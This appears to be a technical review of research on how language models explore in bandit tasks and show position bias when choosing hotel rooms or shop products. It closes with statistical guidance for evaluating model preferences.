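Only one configuration avoided both failures in the hard case. It used GPT-4 at temperature zero, with a prompt that had the model choose between buttons, suggested balancing exploration and exploitation, summarized past results, and told the model to reason, repeating that last instruction at the end. Without the repetition, three of ten runs had suffix failures.

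The researchers then ran the successful prompt 40 times, for 200 rounds each, and compared it with a version that gave the raw history. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% without it. They conclude that the summary is essential. That would limit the remedy, because there may be no simple way to summarise the past in more complex problems. But the difference is between about one run in 40 and five in 40, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2). The raw-history version also had the higher median reward, at 0.65 compared with 0.54, so the argument for the summary depends on how much reward suffix failures are expected to lose in the long run.

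### An unlucky first try

The greedy algorithm shows how a chooser can respond to payoffs and still abandon the best option. In the hard case, it first presses each of the five buttons once.

1. The best button pays nothing on its first press, which happens 40% of the time.
2. At least one of the other four buttons pays, which happens 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴).
3. The best button now has an average of 0, and some other button has an average of 1.
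4. The other button's average falls as it is pressed again, but it can never return to 0 after one payoff. The algorithm therefore never goes back to the best button.

The chance of this sequence is 0.4 × 0.87, or 35%. Later runs of bad luck account for the rest of the 48% in the table.

A record of such a run would show the same button in every round from the sixth or soon after, just like the record of a model that always picks the second button in the list. The causes are quite different, because the greedy algorithm would have settled elsewhere if the first payoffs had been different. A third possible cause is copying, where a model repeats whichever choice is most frequent in its history. Three changes to the experiment can separate these rules:

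| Rule | Payoffs assigned to labels at random in each run | List reordered every round, labels keep their payoffs | History filled with choices of a poor option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far | Finds the best option more often than chance | Stays with the same option | Picks the option with the best average |
| First in the list | Finds it at the rate of chance | Moves to whichever option is now first | Picks the first option |
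| Most frequent past choice | Finds it at the rate of chance | Stays with the same option | Picks the poor option |

Assigning the payoffs to letters at random detects a preference for a letter, since a model that always chose button B would find the best of five buttons only 20% of the time. Reordering the list does not detect this preference, because each letter keeps the same payoffs.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a version of this check. A model drew cards from lettered decks and strongly favoured certain letters in the first round, before it had seen any payoff. The researchers periodically reshuffled the decks, which reduced the effect of order but did not remove it. The model still chose one of the advantageous decks most often, so it had probably learned something from the payoffs.

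The meaning of a label can also affect a model's choices. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that option names bias how models explore. Reordering the list or shuffling neutral letters would not reveal this bias.

### Two planets that pay the same

If two options are equally likely to give a reward, neither is better, so any strong preference must come from something else. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 to look for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. Each planet yielded gold 25% of the time. Every model played 200 runs of 100 rounds at each of four sampling settings.

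The models almost always visited Planet X first. At a temperature of zero, one planet received at least 80% of the visits in 97% of DeepSeek's runs, 95% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-4.1's. Averaged over runs, however, the choices look fairly balanced. Gemini chose Planet X 61% of the time at a temperature of zero, and one of DeepSeek's averages at a temperature of 1 was exactly 50%. The standard deviation between DeepSeek's runs in that case was 45 percentage points, close to the 50 that would result if every run used a single planet throughout. In an earlier experiment with people, the average was also close to even, but the standard deviation was only 18 points.

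Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models turn a small effect of position into a persistent preference. This is convincing for the first visit but less so for the rest of the run, because a model that chose by position throughout would have visited Planet X nearly every time, and DeepSeek ended up on Planet Y about as often as on Planet X. In many runs, early payoffs or chance must have determined where the model settled.

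The researchers also fitted a learning model in which each planet has a value that moves toward its recent payoffs. The log-odds of choosing a planet equal the difference between the two planets' values multiplied by a sensitivity, which the researchers capped at 5. The estimates reached the cap, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models choose almost deterministically. But a planet that pays a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is 0, the log-odds of staying are 1.25, which means a 78% chance of staying and a 22% chance of switching. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of unpaid visits at the strictest setting. Either their sensitivity is much higher than the cap allows, or they tend to repeat their last choice whatever it paid.

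In a second experiment, Planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. At temperature zero, the three models chose Planet X in 95% to 98% of rounds. Because they started with Planet X, this is weak evidence that they can find the better option. Making Planet Y the better option in half of the runs would have been a much stronger test.

Raising the temperature to 2 made the models switch more, but the extra switching was not directed at learning. Gemini chose the better planet 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its total payoff fell from 74 to 50. The researchers attribute the lower payoff to invalid replies, which made up about 2% of all replies. But choosing the worse planet more often accounts for about 16 of the 24 points lost.

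### Copying in a small model, greed in a larger one

The two-planet experiment could not separate copying from a response to payoffs. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They wrote histories of random choices among ten buttons, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and asked each model which button it would press next. The 2B model picked the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its payoff was low. The 27B model did so 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance.

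The larger model tended instead to choose greedily, picking the button with the best payoff among those it had tried. In 50 rounds with ten buttons, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average, while the 9B and 27B models both tried about 65%. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten rounds. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

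A lack of knowledge does not fully explain the greedy choices. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to calculate the UCB score of every button and then act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and about 60% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

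Model size does not reliably predict performance across model families. In *TextBandit* (2025), Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt specified an answer without reasoning, but Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason, so part of its low score may reflect trouble with the format. *Semantic Bandits* dropped Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B after early tests because they explored too little. In the same paper, Qwen3-14B performed about as well as the 32B version.

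### Teaching a model to explore

The simplest remedy in Schmied and colleagues' experiments worked best. They made the model try every button once before it could choose freely, and the 27B model then came close to UCB. This suggests that the model's main problem was failing to try every button, and that it could use the results reasonably well once it had them. But as the greedy example shows, trying each option once is not always enough when payoffs are noisy.

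Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded answers become more likely, had a smaller effect. It raised the share of buttons the 2B model tried by 12 percentage points. When the history contained few repetitions, it cut the copying rate from 70% to 35%, but copying remained common after many repetitions. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Training the 2B model on records of UCB's choices brought its results close to UCB's.

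A model's average results can improve even as its suffix failures increase. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on problems with five options and tested it in 64 runs of 300 rounds. Before training, the model chose the best option in 63% of rounds and had no suffix failures, meaning runs in which it never chose the best option after round 150. It received a summary of past results and reasoned before each choice, two features of GPT-4's successful prompt. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching UCB's choices, it chose the best option in 86% of rounds but had suffix failures in six of the 64 runs. UCB itself had them in three.

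The model's written reasoning suggests why. UCB's bonus for an option is C × √(ln t ÷ N), where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times UCB has tried the option, and C is a constant, here 0.5. For an option tried twice, the bonus is 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300. The bonus keeps growing while UCB ignores the option, so UCB eventually tries it again. The trained model usually wrote a formula with ln(N + 1) in place of ln t. The bonus for an option tried twice is then 0.37 in every round, so the model may never try an option again after two bad results.

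A smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, did not improve when trained only on the payoffs from its choices, but it did when UCB served as a teacher. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of working out which early choices led to a good result many rounds later.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often commit early to a worse option unless the prompt directly tells them to explore. An evaluator who adds this instruction learns whether a model can explore when told to, but not whether it explores by default.

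### Newer models and longer reasoning

To do well in a bandit task, a model has to gather useful evidence and then draw the right conclusion from it. Newer models have improved much more at drawing conclusions than at gathering evidence.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploitation alone by giving each model a finished record of payoffs for five options and asking which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially with long records and small gaps between the options' averages, which partly explains their failures in the earlier bandit experiments. GPT-5-mini was right every time.

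The greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest average, yet it abandoned the best option in 48% of runs in the hard case. GPT-5-mini's perfect score therefore does not show that it would avoid suffix failures. On harder problems, where the best option depended on a description of the situation, even GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression.

Harris and Slivkins got better results by having the language model propose a short list of options and UCB choose among them. On a film recommendation task with ten candidates, lists from Mistral 7B scored 735 points and lists from Qwen 2.5 scored 672, compared with 570 for random lists. Both models are fairly weak, so this remedy does not depend on the model being able to explore by itself.

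In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured both parts in one task. One of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, and the other three did so half the time. The player pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the unusual one. The presses earned nothing, so a player's only reason to stay with a button was to learn about it.

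Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor choices of what to press by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing what to press, and the difference was significant in all but one case.

GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. On average, given the evidence so far, the button it pressed had about a 25% chance of being the unusual one, the same as at the start. Pressing at random would give this figure, but so would always pressing the same button. With extended reasoning, the average chance rose to 61% by the end of the longest games.

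The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. They measured directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it, separately from random variation in choices. With two options and fixed average payoffs, reasoning raised directed exploration to human levels. With four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, the reasoning models still explored less effectively than people, although some earned about as much.

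Poor exploration therefore persisted at least into the GPT-5 generation, but GPT-4's difficulty in reading a simple record has largely disappeared. It is less clear whether suffix failures are still common, because none of these studies has repeated the original five-button test on GPT-5 or a later model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' figure of more than 60% describes one prompt and a model from 2023.

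## Shopping and hotel booking

A shopping assistant, unlike a player in a bandit task, can see prices, ratings and descriptions from the start, but it has to weigh them against each other, often without knowing how much the customer cares about each. These assistants are already in commercial use, so a habit of picking the first listing can cost customers money and shift sales between sellers.

### 240 pairs of hotel rooms

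In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The researchers told the model to decide for a user and answer only A or B. They set the temperature to zero and asked about every pair again with the rooms swapped.

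For each language model, they fitted a logit model, a form of random utility model. In the logit model, the log-odds of choosing a room are a weighted sum of the differences between the two rooms, plus a constant for any lean toward A or B. Willingness to pay for an amenity is its weight divided by the weight on price, with the sign reversed. If club access adds 2 to the log-odds and each extra HK$1,000 subtracts 2, club access is worth HK$1,000.

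Reusens and colleagues got usable estimates from only three of the seven language models and dropped Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku. They found three recurring problems among the dropped models: the rooms' features explained little of the choices, the models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some of the fitted weights implied a preference for higher prices. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room. The researchers do not report which problems each of the other three had.

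Poor fit alone cannot show whether a language model chose mostly by position or almost at random. The researchers measured fit against a baseline that contains only the constant. Fit is close to zero if a language model picks the first room 95% of the time regardless of the rooms' features, because the features then add almost nothing to the baseline, but it is also close to zero if the choices look like coin flips. The constant would distinguish the two cases, but the study doesn't report coefficients for the models it dropped.

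Reusens and colleagues suggest that smaller models may answer more randomly. At temperature zero, however, a model's answer to a given prompt hardly varies, so the unexplained choices more likely come from the position of the options, or from rules that a weighted sum cannot describe, such as valuing a high floor only when the room has a harbour view.

### What swapping the rooms changed

The table gives results for the three remaining models, with the original order before the slash and the swapped order after it. The last row shows the constant divided by the weight on price, which is the price difference that would offset the lean toward one position.

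| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for room B | −1.98 / −1.93 | 0.12 / 0.83 | −2.42 / −2.89 |
| Weight on price (standardised) | −1.17 / −1.65 | −3.12 / −3.54 | −13.25 / −10.67 |
| Value of club access (HK$) | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 |
| Value of the favoured position (HK$) | 960 / 660 (A) | 20 / 130 (B) | 100 / 150 (A) |

Llama and Gemini each leaned toward A by a similar amount in both orders, so the lean came from A's position or letter rather than the rooms. Gemini had the largest constant, but it also gave price far more weight, so a price difference of HK$150 would cancel its lean. Cancelling Llama's lean would take a difference at least four times as large. If we compared only the constants, Gemini would look the most biased of the three models, even though it was the strongest.

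The researchers say GPT-4o shows little or no systematic order bias. But in the swapped order, its constant was statistically significant and implies it would pick B in about 70% of evenly matched pairs.

Swapping the rooms also considerably changed how much the models would pay for some amenities. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365, and Llama's for a better minibar rose from HK$325 to HK$517. Gemini's values changed by 15% or less for five of the six amenities. A constant bonus for one position should not change these values, because the constant in the logit model absorbs it. Either the estimates were imprecise or the effect of position varied from pair to pair.

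### Why willingness to pay becomes unstable

The ratio of two weights can be compared across models even when some models choose more noisily than others. If one model responds to everything a tenth as strongly as another, both of its weights are a tenth as large and their ratio is the same. Two models can therefore have the same willingness to pay even though one nearly always takes the better deal and the other takes it only slightly more than half the time.

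Estimating the ratio is much harder for the second model. Let W be willingness to pay. If the errors in the two weights are independent, its standard error is approximately

SE(W) ≈ √(SE(amenity)² + W² × SE(price)²) ÷ |weight on price|.

If an amenity adds 1 to the log-odds and each HK$1,000 in price subtracts 2, the amenity is worth HK$500. These weights are close to what the researchers found for Llama 3.3 70B and a harbour view in the original order. If both weights have a standard error of 0.2, the HK$500 estimate has a standard error of about HK$110.

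If both weights were ten times smaller with the same standard errors, the amenity would still be worth HK$500, but the standard error of that value would rise to about HK$1,100. Even this figure understates the uncertainty, because the approximation fails when the denominator, the price weight, may be zero. The true price weight would be −0.2, so an estimate of −0.01 would multiply the value of every amenity by twenty. There is also a 16% chance that the estimated price weight would be positive, in which case the model would appear to prefer high prices and every amenity it values would get a negative willingness to pay.

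A model that always picks the first room is an even more extreme case. Its choices contain no information about either weight, so they fit any ratio between the two. For the open models that Reusens and colleagues dropped, a researcher could instead read the scores for the answer letters with the rooms listed in both orders, then fit the weights to the part of the scores that depends on the rooms' content.

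Strong models can produce unstable figures for a different reason. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night. This estimate is the weight on club access divided by the weight on price, which was small because Gemini had little reason to consider price. The two rooms in a choice never differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so the experiment could not distinguish HK$92,562 from HK$20,000. When the prompt also included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, the weight on price became positive.

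For a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. A logit model cannot estimate finite weights from choices that price predicts perfectly, so the researchers reported none. An evaluator who saw only that the estimation had failed could mistake Gemini's complete consistency for indifference.

The wording of the descriptions affected the values too. When the researchers removed a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They take this as a sign that hotels could influence an assistant by writing longer descriptions. The concern is reasonable, but the clause also described what the club offered, so some reduction makes sense.

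*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, also had to exclude a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, from its main estimates because position drove the model's choices. These estimates express the influence of sellers' cues as equivalent price changes. Across the audit's 14,976 trials, the shoppers chose the first option 56.3% of the time, rising to about 65% when the cue was weak. Published price equivalents therefore come mostly from models that respond to content, and readers who compare them may underestimate how common fixed-position choice is in cheaper models.

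### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The models received a screenshot, explained their reasoning and put one product in the basket. The researchers did not use reasoning models or optional thinking modes, partly because these take longer to respond.

In tests of simple rationality, all eight listings were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. The positions were shuffled, so a model that always picked the same position would fail 87.5% of the time, as would one that picked at random. The table shows how often each model failed.

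| Model | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | One rating higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models generally failed less often, and the improvement on price was large. But on ratings, Claude Sonnet 4 failed about four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better on ratings than the newer GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so release date poorly predicted performance across developers.

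The models' explanations suggest several causes. Some treated all eight products as identical, especially when the price difference was 1%. Others noticed the better listing but rejected it without giving a reason, dismissed it as a display error, or said they preferred the "standard" price. When a model saw no difference between the products, their position could affect its choice only by breaking a tie. If Claude Sonnet 3.5 always took the 1% discount when it noticed it and otherwise ignored price, it noticed the discount in only about 27% of trials. This estimate is only illustrative, because the written reasons may not be the real causes.

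### Different favourite places

To measure trade-offs, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They fitted a logit model with separate terms for rows and columns. The table gives the chance, calculated from those terms, of choosing the product in each place if all eight products were otherwise equal. An even split would give each place 12.5%.

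| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 12% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed in their preferred column. Compared with an even split across positions, GPT-4.1 would choose a product moved to the top left corner three times as often, and Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it slightly less often.

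The researchers also expressed the effect of the top row as a price increase. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could raise the price by 113% and keep the same chance of being chosen. The increase was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are also ratios, but they are far more stable than those for the small models choosing hotels, because each model's weight on price was about 20 standard errors or more from zero.

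Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly change the position effects in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's top-row effect from 0.66 to 0.42 in log-odds. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the layout of the page cannot be the only cause. In the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini favoured the third.

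### More reasoning in the same model

A real shop has more than eight products, so position can affect both which listings an agent opens and which it buys. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) examined opening and buying separately in 7,000 sessions with five models, with varying amounts of reasoning. The agents searched more widely than human shoppers in field data. They were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, though this effect was smaller than for people. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

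At the choice stage, position effects occurred mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort also reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one.

Changing only a model's effort setting gives better evidence about reasoning than Wang and colleagues' comparison between models, in which the reasoning models were also stronger. The weights, training data and developer stay the same, so they can't explain the difference. If the sessions are otherwise comparable, the extra reasoning must have caused it, either directly or by changing what the agent looked at before it chose.

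The comparison cannot show what training a model to reason does, because every effort setting uses the same trained model.

The effect of position on choices can also shrink while the position term stays the same. Suppose first place adds 1 to an option's log-odds and second place subtracts 1. If the content difference favors the option by 1, moving it from second place to first raises its share from 50% to 88%. If more reasoning increases the content difference to 4, the same move raises its share from 95% to 99%, which the customer would rarely notice.

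Agents can search too little even at high reasoning effort. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an environment that used sponsored slots and other devices to steer them. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort failed in 50 episodes. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the requirements, though the best one was further down. Analyzing only the final choice would miss this failure, because the agent never compared the product it bought with the best one.

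### Repeatable choices that differ between models

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families for the probability that a described traveller would fly to each of 300 US airports. The study repeated each request up to 20 times at temperature 0.2, and also ran versions with restaurants and household products.

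The most probable destinations settled quickly, but the less likely ones kept changing. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the list of destinations given any probability by the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, almost stopped growing after three samples. This took four samples for the 405B Llama model and 17 for the 8B. Over 20 samples, the 8B model named 100 different airports, compared with 54 for the 405B and 32 for the 70B. The 8B model also gave its most probable destination a probability of only 9%, about half the figure for the two larger models. This is consistent with other studies in which weaker models made flatter choices, although the 70B model's choices were more concentrated than those of the much larger 405B.

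These are probabilities that the models wrote down, not rates at which they chose. A model that repeatedly gives Chicago a probability of 17% might pick Chicago every time if it had to name one airport. The study is therefore evidence about how repeatable stated preferences are, and its probabilities can't be compared directly with choice probabilities from letter scores.

Each model's answers were repeatable, but the models often disagreed with each other. For 20 imaginary travellers, the 70B and 405B models gave the same top destination 30% of the time, and the 70B and 8B models did so 5% of the time. Replacing the 8B model with either larger one changed the probabilities more than any tested change to the prompt, such as changing the traveller's age. Switching between the two larger models changed the probabilities about as much as changing the age did.

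With the products in the mock shop shuffled, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time.

Neither repeatability nor agreement shows that a choice is good for the customer. Huang and colleagues did not compare the models' answers with real travellers' preferences, so even a destination that every model put first could be a poor prediction. Judging quality requires an outside standard, such as a person's own choices or a set of identical products with different prices.

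## Reading these patterns in an evaluation

An evaluator has to find out what produced an even split between two products, job candidates or policies before interpreting it. Most of the checks below only require rearranging the same questions.

### A procedure

1. Check that the answers are valid, separately for each order. This rules out a failure to follow the format, which can look like indifference. If 40% of replies are invalid and the model picks x in 80% of the others, counting each invalid reply as half a vote for each option lowers the result to 68%.
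2. Report the results for each order. This rules out confusing fixed-position choice with near-uniform choice, which have the same average.
3. Swap the labels and the places independently, which gives four versions of each pair. This rules out blaming the place for an effect of the letter. Dividing the planned trials among the four versions adds no queries.
4. Include pairs with an obvious answer. If the model gets these right in both orders, it can read such options and use the answer format. Several kinds are necessary, because a deadline that settled the answer for any human reader barely affected one small model's choices between payments.
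5. Vary the gap between the options. If the share of x rises steadily as x improves, the model responds to content, even if it splits evenly on the original pair.
6. Sample at a temperature above zero or read the scores. At temperature zero, a tiny lead in the scores looks the same as a strong preference.
7. Fit a model with a position term. This keeps position bias from making a preference look weaker than it is.

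Two measures from *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) are useful for the second step. A model has repetition consistency on a pair if it gives the same answer every time in a given order. It has permutation consistency if it always picks the same item in both orders. A model that always picks the first option has repetition consistency but not permutation consistency, and a model that chooses at random has neither. However, both measures are all-or-nothing. A model that picks x 95% of the time gives the same answer in all twelve trials only 54% of the time, so the counts are more informative.

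Vardasbi and colleagues asked three unnamed models about pairs from five datasets, twelve times in each order. For every model and dataset, all twelve answers matched in at least one order for at least 93% of pairs. The position model predicts this, because content and position favour the same option in one of the two orders. The temperature was only 0.1, and at that setting a score gap of 0.55 is enough to produce twelve matching answers 95% of the time. At temperature 1, the same gap would give a choice rate of 63%.

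They also found that, within one dataset, a model could favour the earlier item in some pairs and the later item in others, as in the résumé tests. The evaluator should therefore let the position term vary between pairs if there are enough trials.

### Three results from 100 trials per order

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose between x and y 200 times at temperature 1, with x first in 100 trials and second in the other 100. The table shows three possible results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

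| Times x won when first / second | Average | Position term | Content signal | Share of x without position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 / 2 | 50% | 3.89 | 0.00 (−0.99 to 0.99) | 50% (27% to 73%) |
| 52 / 49 | 50.5% | 0.06 | 0.02 (−0.26 to 0.30) | 50.5% (44% to 57%) |
| 92 / 17 | 54.5% | 2.01 | 0.43 (−0.02 to 0.87) | 60.5% (50% to 71%) |

For the last row, the calculation is as follows:

1. When x comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are ln(92/8) = 2.44.
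2. When x comes second, they are ln(17/83) = −1.59.
3. Half the sum is 0.43, the content signal. Converting it back to a probability gives 60.5%.
4. Half the difference is 2.01, the position term.
5. The standard error of both is ½ × √(1/92 + 1/8 + 1/17 + 1/83) = 0.23. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side.

The interval for the content signal just includes zero, so these 200 trials suggest a preference for x but do not establish it (p ≈ 0.06). The plain average, with an interval from 50% to 59%, is almost equally strong evidence. Removing the effect of position changes the estimated size of the preference much more than the strength of the evidence for it.

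Counts of 98 and 2 show fixed-position choice. They are weak evidence about the content signal, because only four of the 200 answers went against the favoured position. One more choice of x in each order, giving 99 and 3, would move the estimated share of x without position bias from 50% to 64%.

Counts of 100 and 0 would place no limit on the content signal. True rates of 99.999% and 2.5%, which imply a 98% preference for x, would produce those counts about 8% of the time. So would rates of 97.5% and 0.001%, which imply a 98% preference for y.

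With counts of 52 and 49, the model chose almost evenly, and here the interval rules out a strong preference at this temperature. These counts can't distinguish a model that finds the two options equal from one that responds weakly to all options, but its choices on the pairs with obvious answers can.

### How many trials

An evaluator needs about 390 trials per order to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and assuming position has no effect. With 100 trials per order, the chance of detecting the difference is about 29%.

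Position bias raises the number considerably. In the table, the content signal is always 0.2, so the model would choose x 55% of the time without position bias.

| Position term | Share of x when first / second | Trials needed per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% / 55% | 390 |
| 1 | 77% / 31% | 500 |
| 2 | 90% / 14% | 940 |
| 3 | 96% / 6% | 2,200 |
| 4 | 99% / 2% | 5,600 |

A short pilot can provide a rough estimate of the position term, which the evaluator can then use to choose the number of trials for a single pair. To describe a model's preferences over a whole subject, testing more pairs is usually better than repeating a few pairs hundreds of times, because repetition does not show how much preferences differ between pairs.

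Vardasbi and colleagues kept asking about each pair in both orders until one option was ahead. This took 81% fewer calls on average than asking 24 times about every pair, with similar accuracy. The method is good for finding which option a model prefers but poor for measuring how strong the preference is. If a model chose x 60% of the time in either order, the method would pick x 69% of the time, usually after only two to four calls.

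### Reading probabilities instead of counting choices

For a one-token reply, reading the scores once replaces all of these repetitions. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) extend the method to replies in which the model writes a few words before naming its choice. They asked GPT-4o to choose between buying Pampers nappies, Huggies nappies or neither. Huggies cost 30 cents each, and the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents. They collected 1,000 replies at each of the 16 prices, with the temperature set to 1.

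Most replies began with words such as "I would choose", and the first token of the brand name determined the choice. Sun and Zhang recorded the probability of each option at that token and called these probabilities the model's belief. Given the words already written, the belief in a brand is exactly the chance that the model will choose it. Averaging this belief over all the openings the model might write therefore gives the same result as counting choices over an unlimited number of replies.

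Beliefs vary less from reply to reply than choices do, because a choice is recorded as 0 or 1, while a belief can be any value in between. To estimate the effect of price to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, Sun and Zhang needed 5 replies per price using beliefs and 93 using choices. For an estimate within 5%, they needed 16 and 383 replies, respectively.

The equivalence requires sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, because other settings change which opening words the model writes and may change the average belief. The gain largely disappears with reasoning models, because their answer is often fixed before they state it and their developers may hide part of the reasoning.

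Measuring a preference more precisely does not remove position bias. Only the price of Pampers changed between the prompts, so the two brands always appeared in the same order. GPT-4o's estimated preference for Pampers may partly reflect that order.

Scores can also show effects that are hard to see in choice rates. Ren and colleagues ran experiments with imaginary users who had no preference on the question asked. An irrelevant trait of the user had almost the same average effect on the log-odds in Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, but it moved the choice probability by 27 percentage points in Qwen and 64 in Gemma. Qwen usually leaned much further toward one option to begin with, so the same change in log-odds changed its probabilities less.

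Very small differences in the scores may be numerical noise. When software processes prompts in batches, it pads the shorter ones, and Ren and colleagues found that the amount of padding could alter the scores. They could not distinguish log-odds changes below about 0.5 from this effect. The content signal of 0.43 in the worked example would be too small to trust if the scores had this problem. Padding every prompt to the same length removes this effect.

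### Five explanations for an even split

Even after correcting for position, a result near 50% has at least five possible explanations:

- The model is indifferent between these two options.
- It cannot understand or compare them.
- It has a preference but lapses on many trials, meaning that it answers at random.
- It prefers x under some wordings and y under others.
- Its developers trained it to stay neutral on the subject.

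The table gives an observation that would help to separate each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Indifference or inability | Improve one option clearly. An indifferent model moves toward it, while a model that cannot compare the options stays near 50%. |
| Indifference or lapses | Use pairs with an obvious answer. An indifferent model makes almost no errors, while lapses cause errors there too. |
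| Indifference or opposite preferences | Separate the results by wording. Indifference gives about 50% under each, while opposite preferences give, for example, 90% and 10%. |
| Indifference or trained neutrality | Widen the gap within the sensitive subject. An indifferent model starts to take sides, while a neutrally trained one may stay even. |
| Inability or lapses | Make the obvious pairs longer or more complicated. Errors from inability increase, while the lapse rate should stay the same. |
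| Inability or opposite preferences | Separate the results by wording. Inability gives no strong preference under any of them. |
| Inability or trained neutrality | Ask a factual question about the options, such as which policy costs more. A model trained to be neutral can still answer it. |
| Lapses or opposite preferences | Separate the results by wording. Lapses weaken the same preference under each, while opposite preferences change sides. |
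| Lapses or trained neutrality | Test obvious pairs on an uncontroversial subject. Lapses persist there, while neutrality disappears. |
| Opposite preferences or trained neutrality | Separate the results by wording. Trained neutrality does not produce strong choices for opposite sides. |

Several explanations can be true at once, and some of these tests are weaker than others. Separating the results by wording does not help if a model switches between rankings across repetitions of the same prompt. Neutrality training can also generalise beyond the subjects developers intended.

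A correct answer to a factual question also does not prove that the model uses the fact when it chooses. In 515 of the 800 model-item combinations that Ren and colleagues tested, the model reported a user's neutrality with at least 90% accuracy, but an unrelated trait still shifted its choices by more than 15 points.
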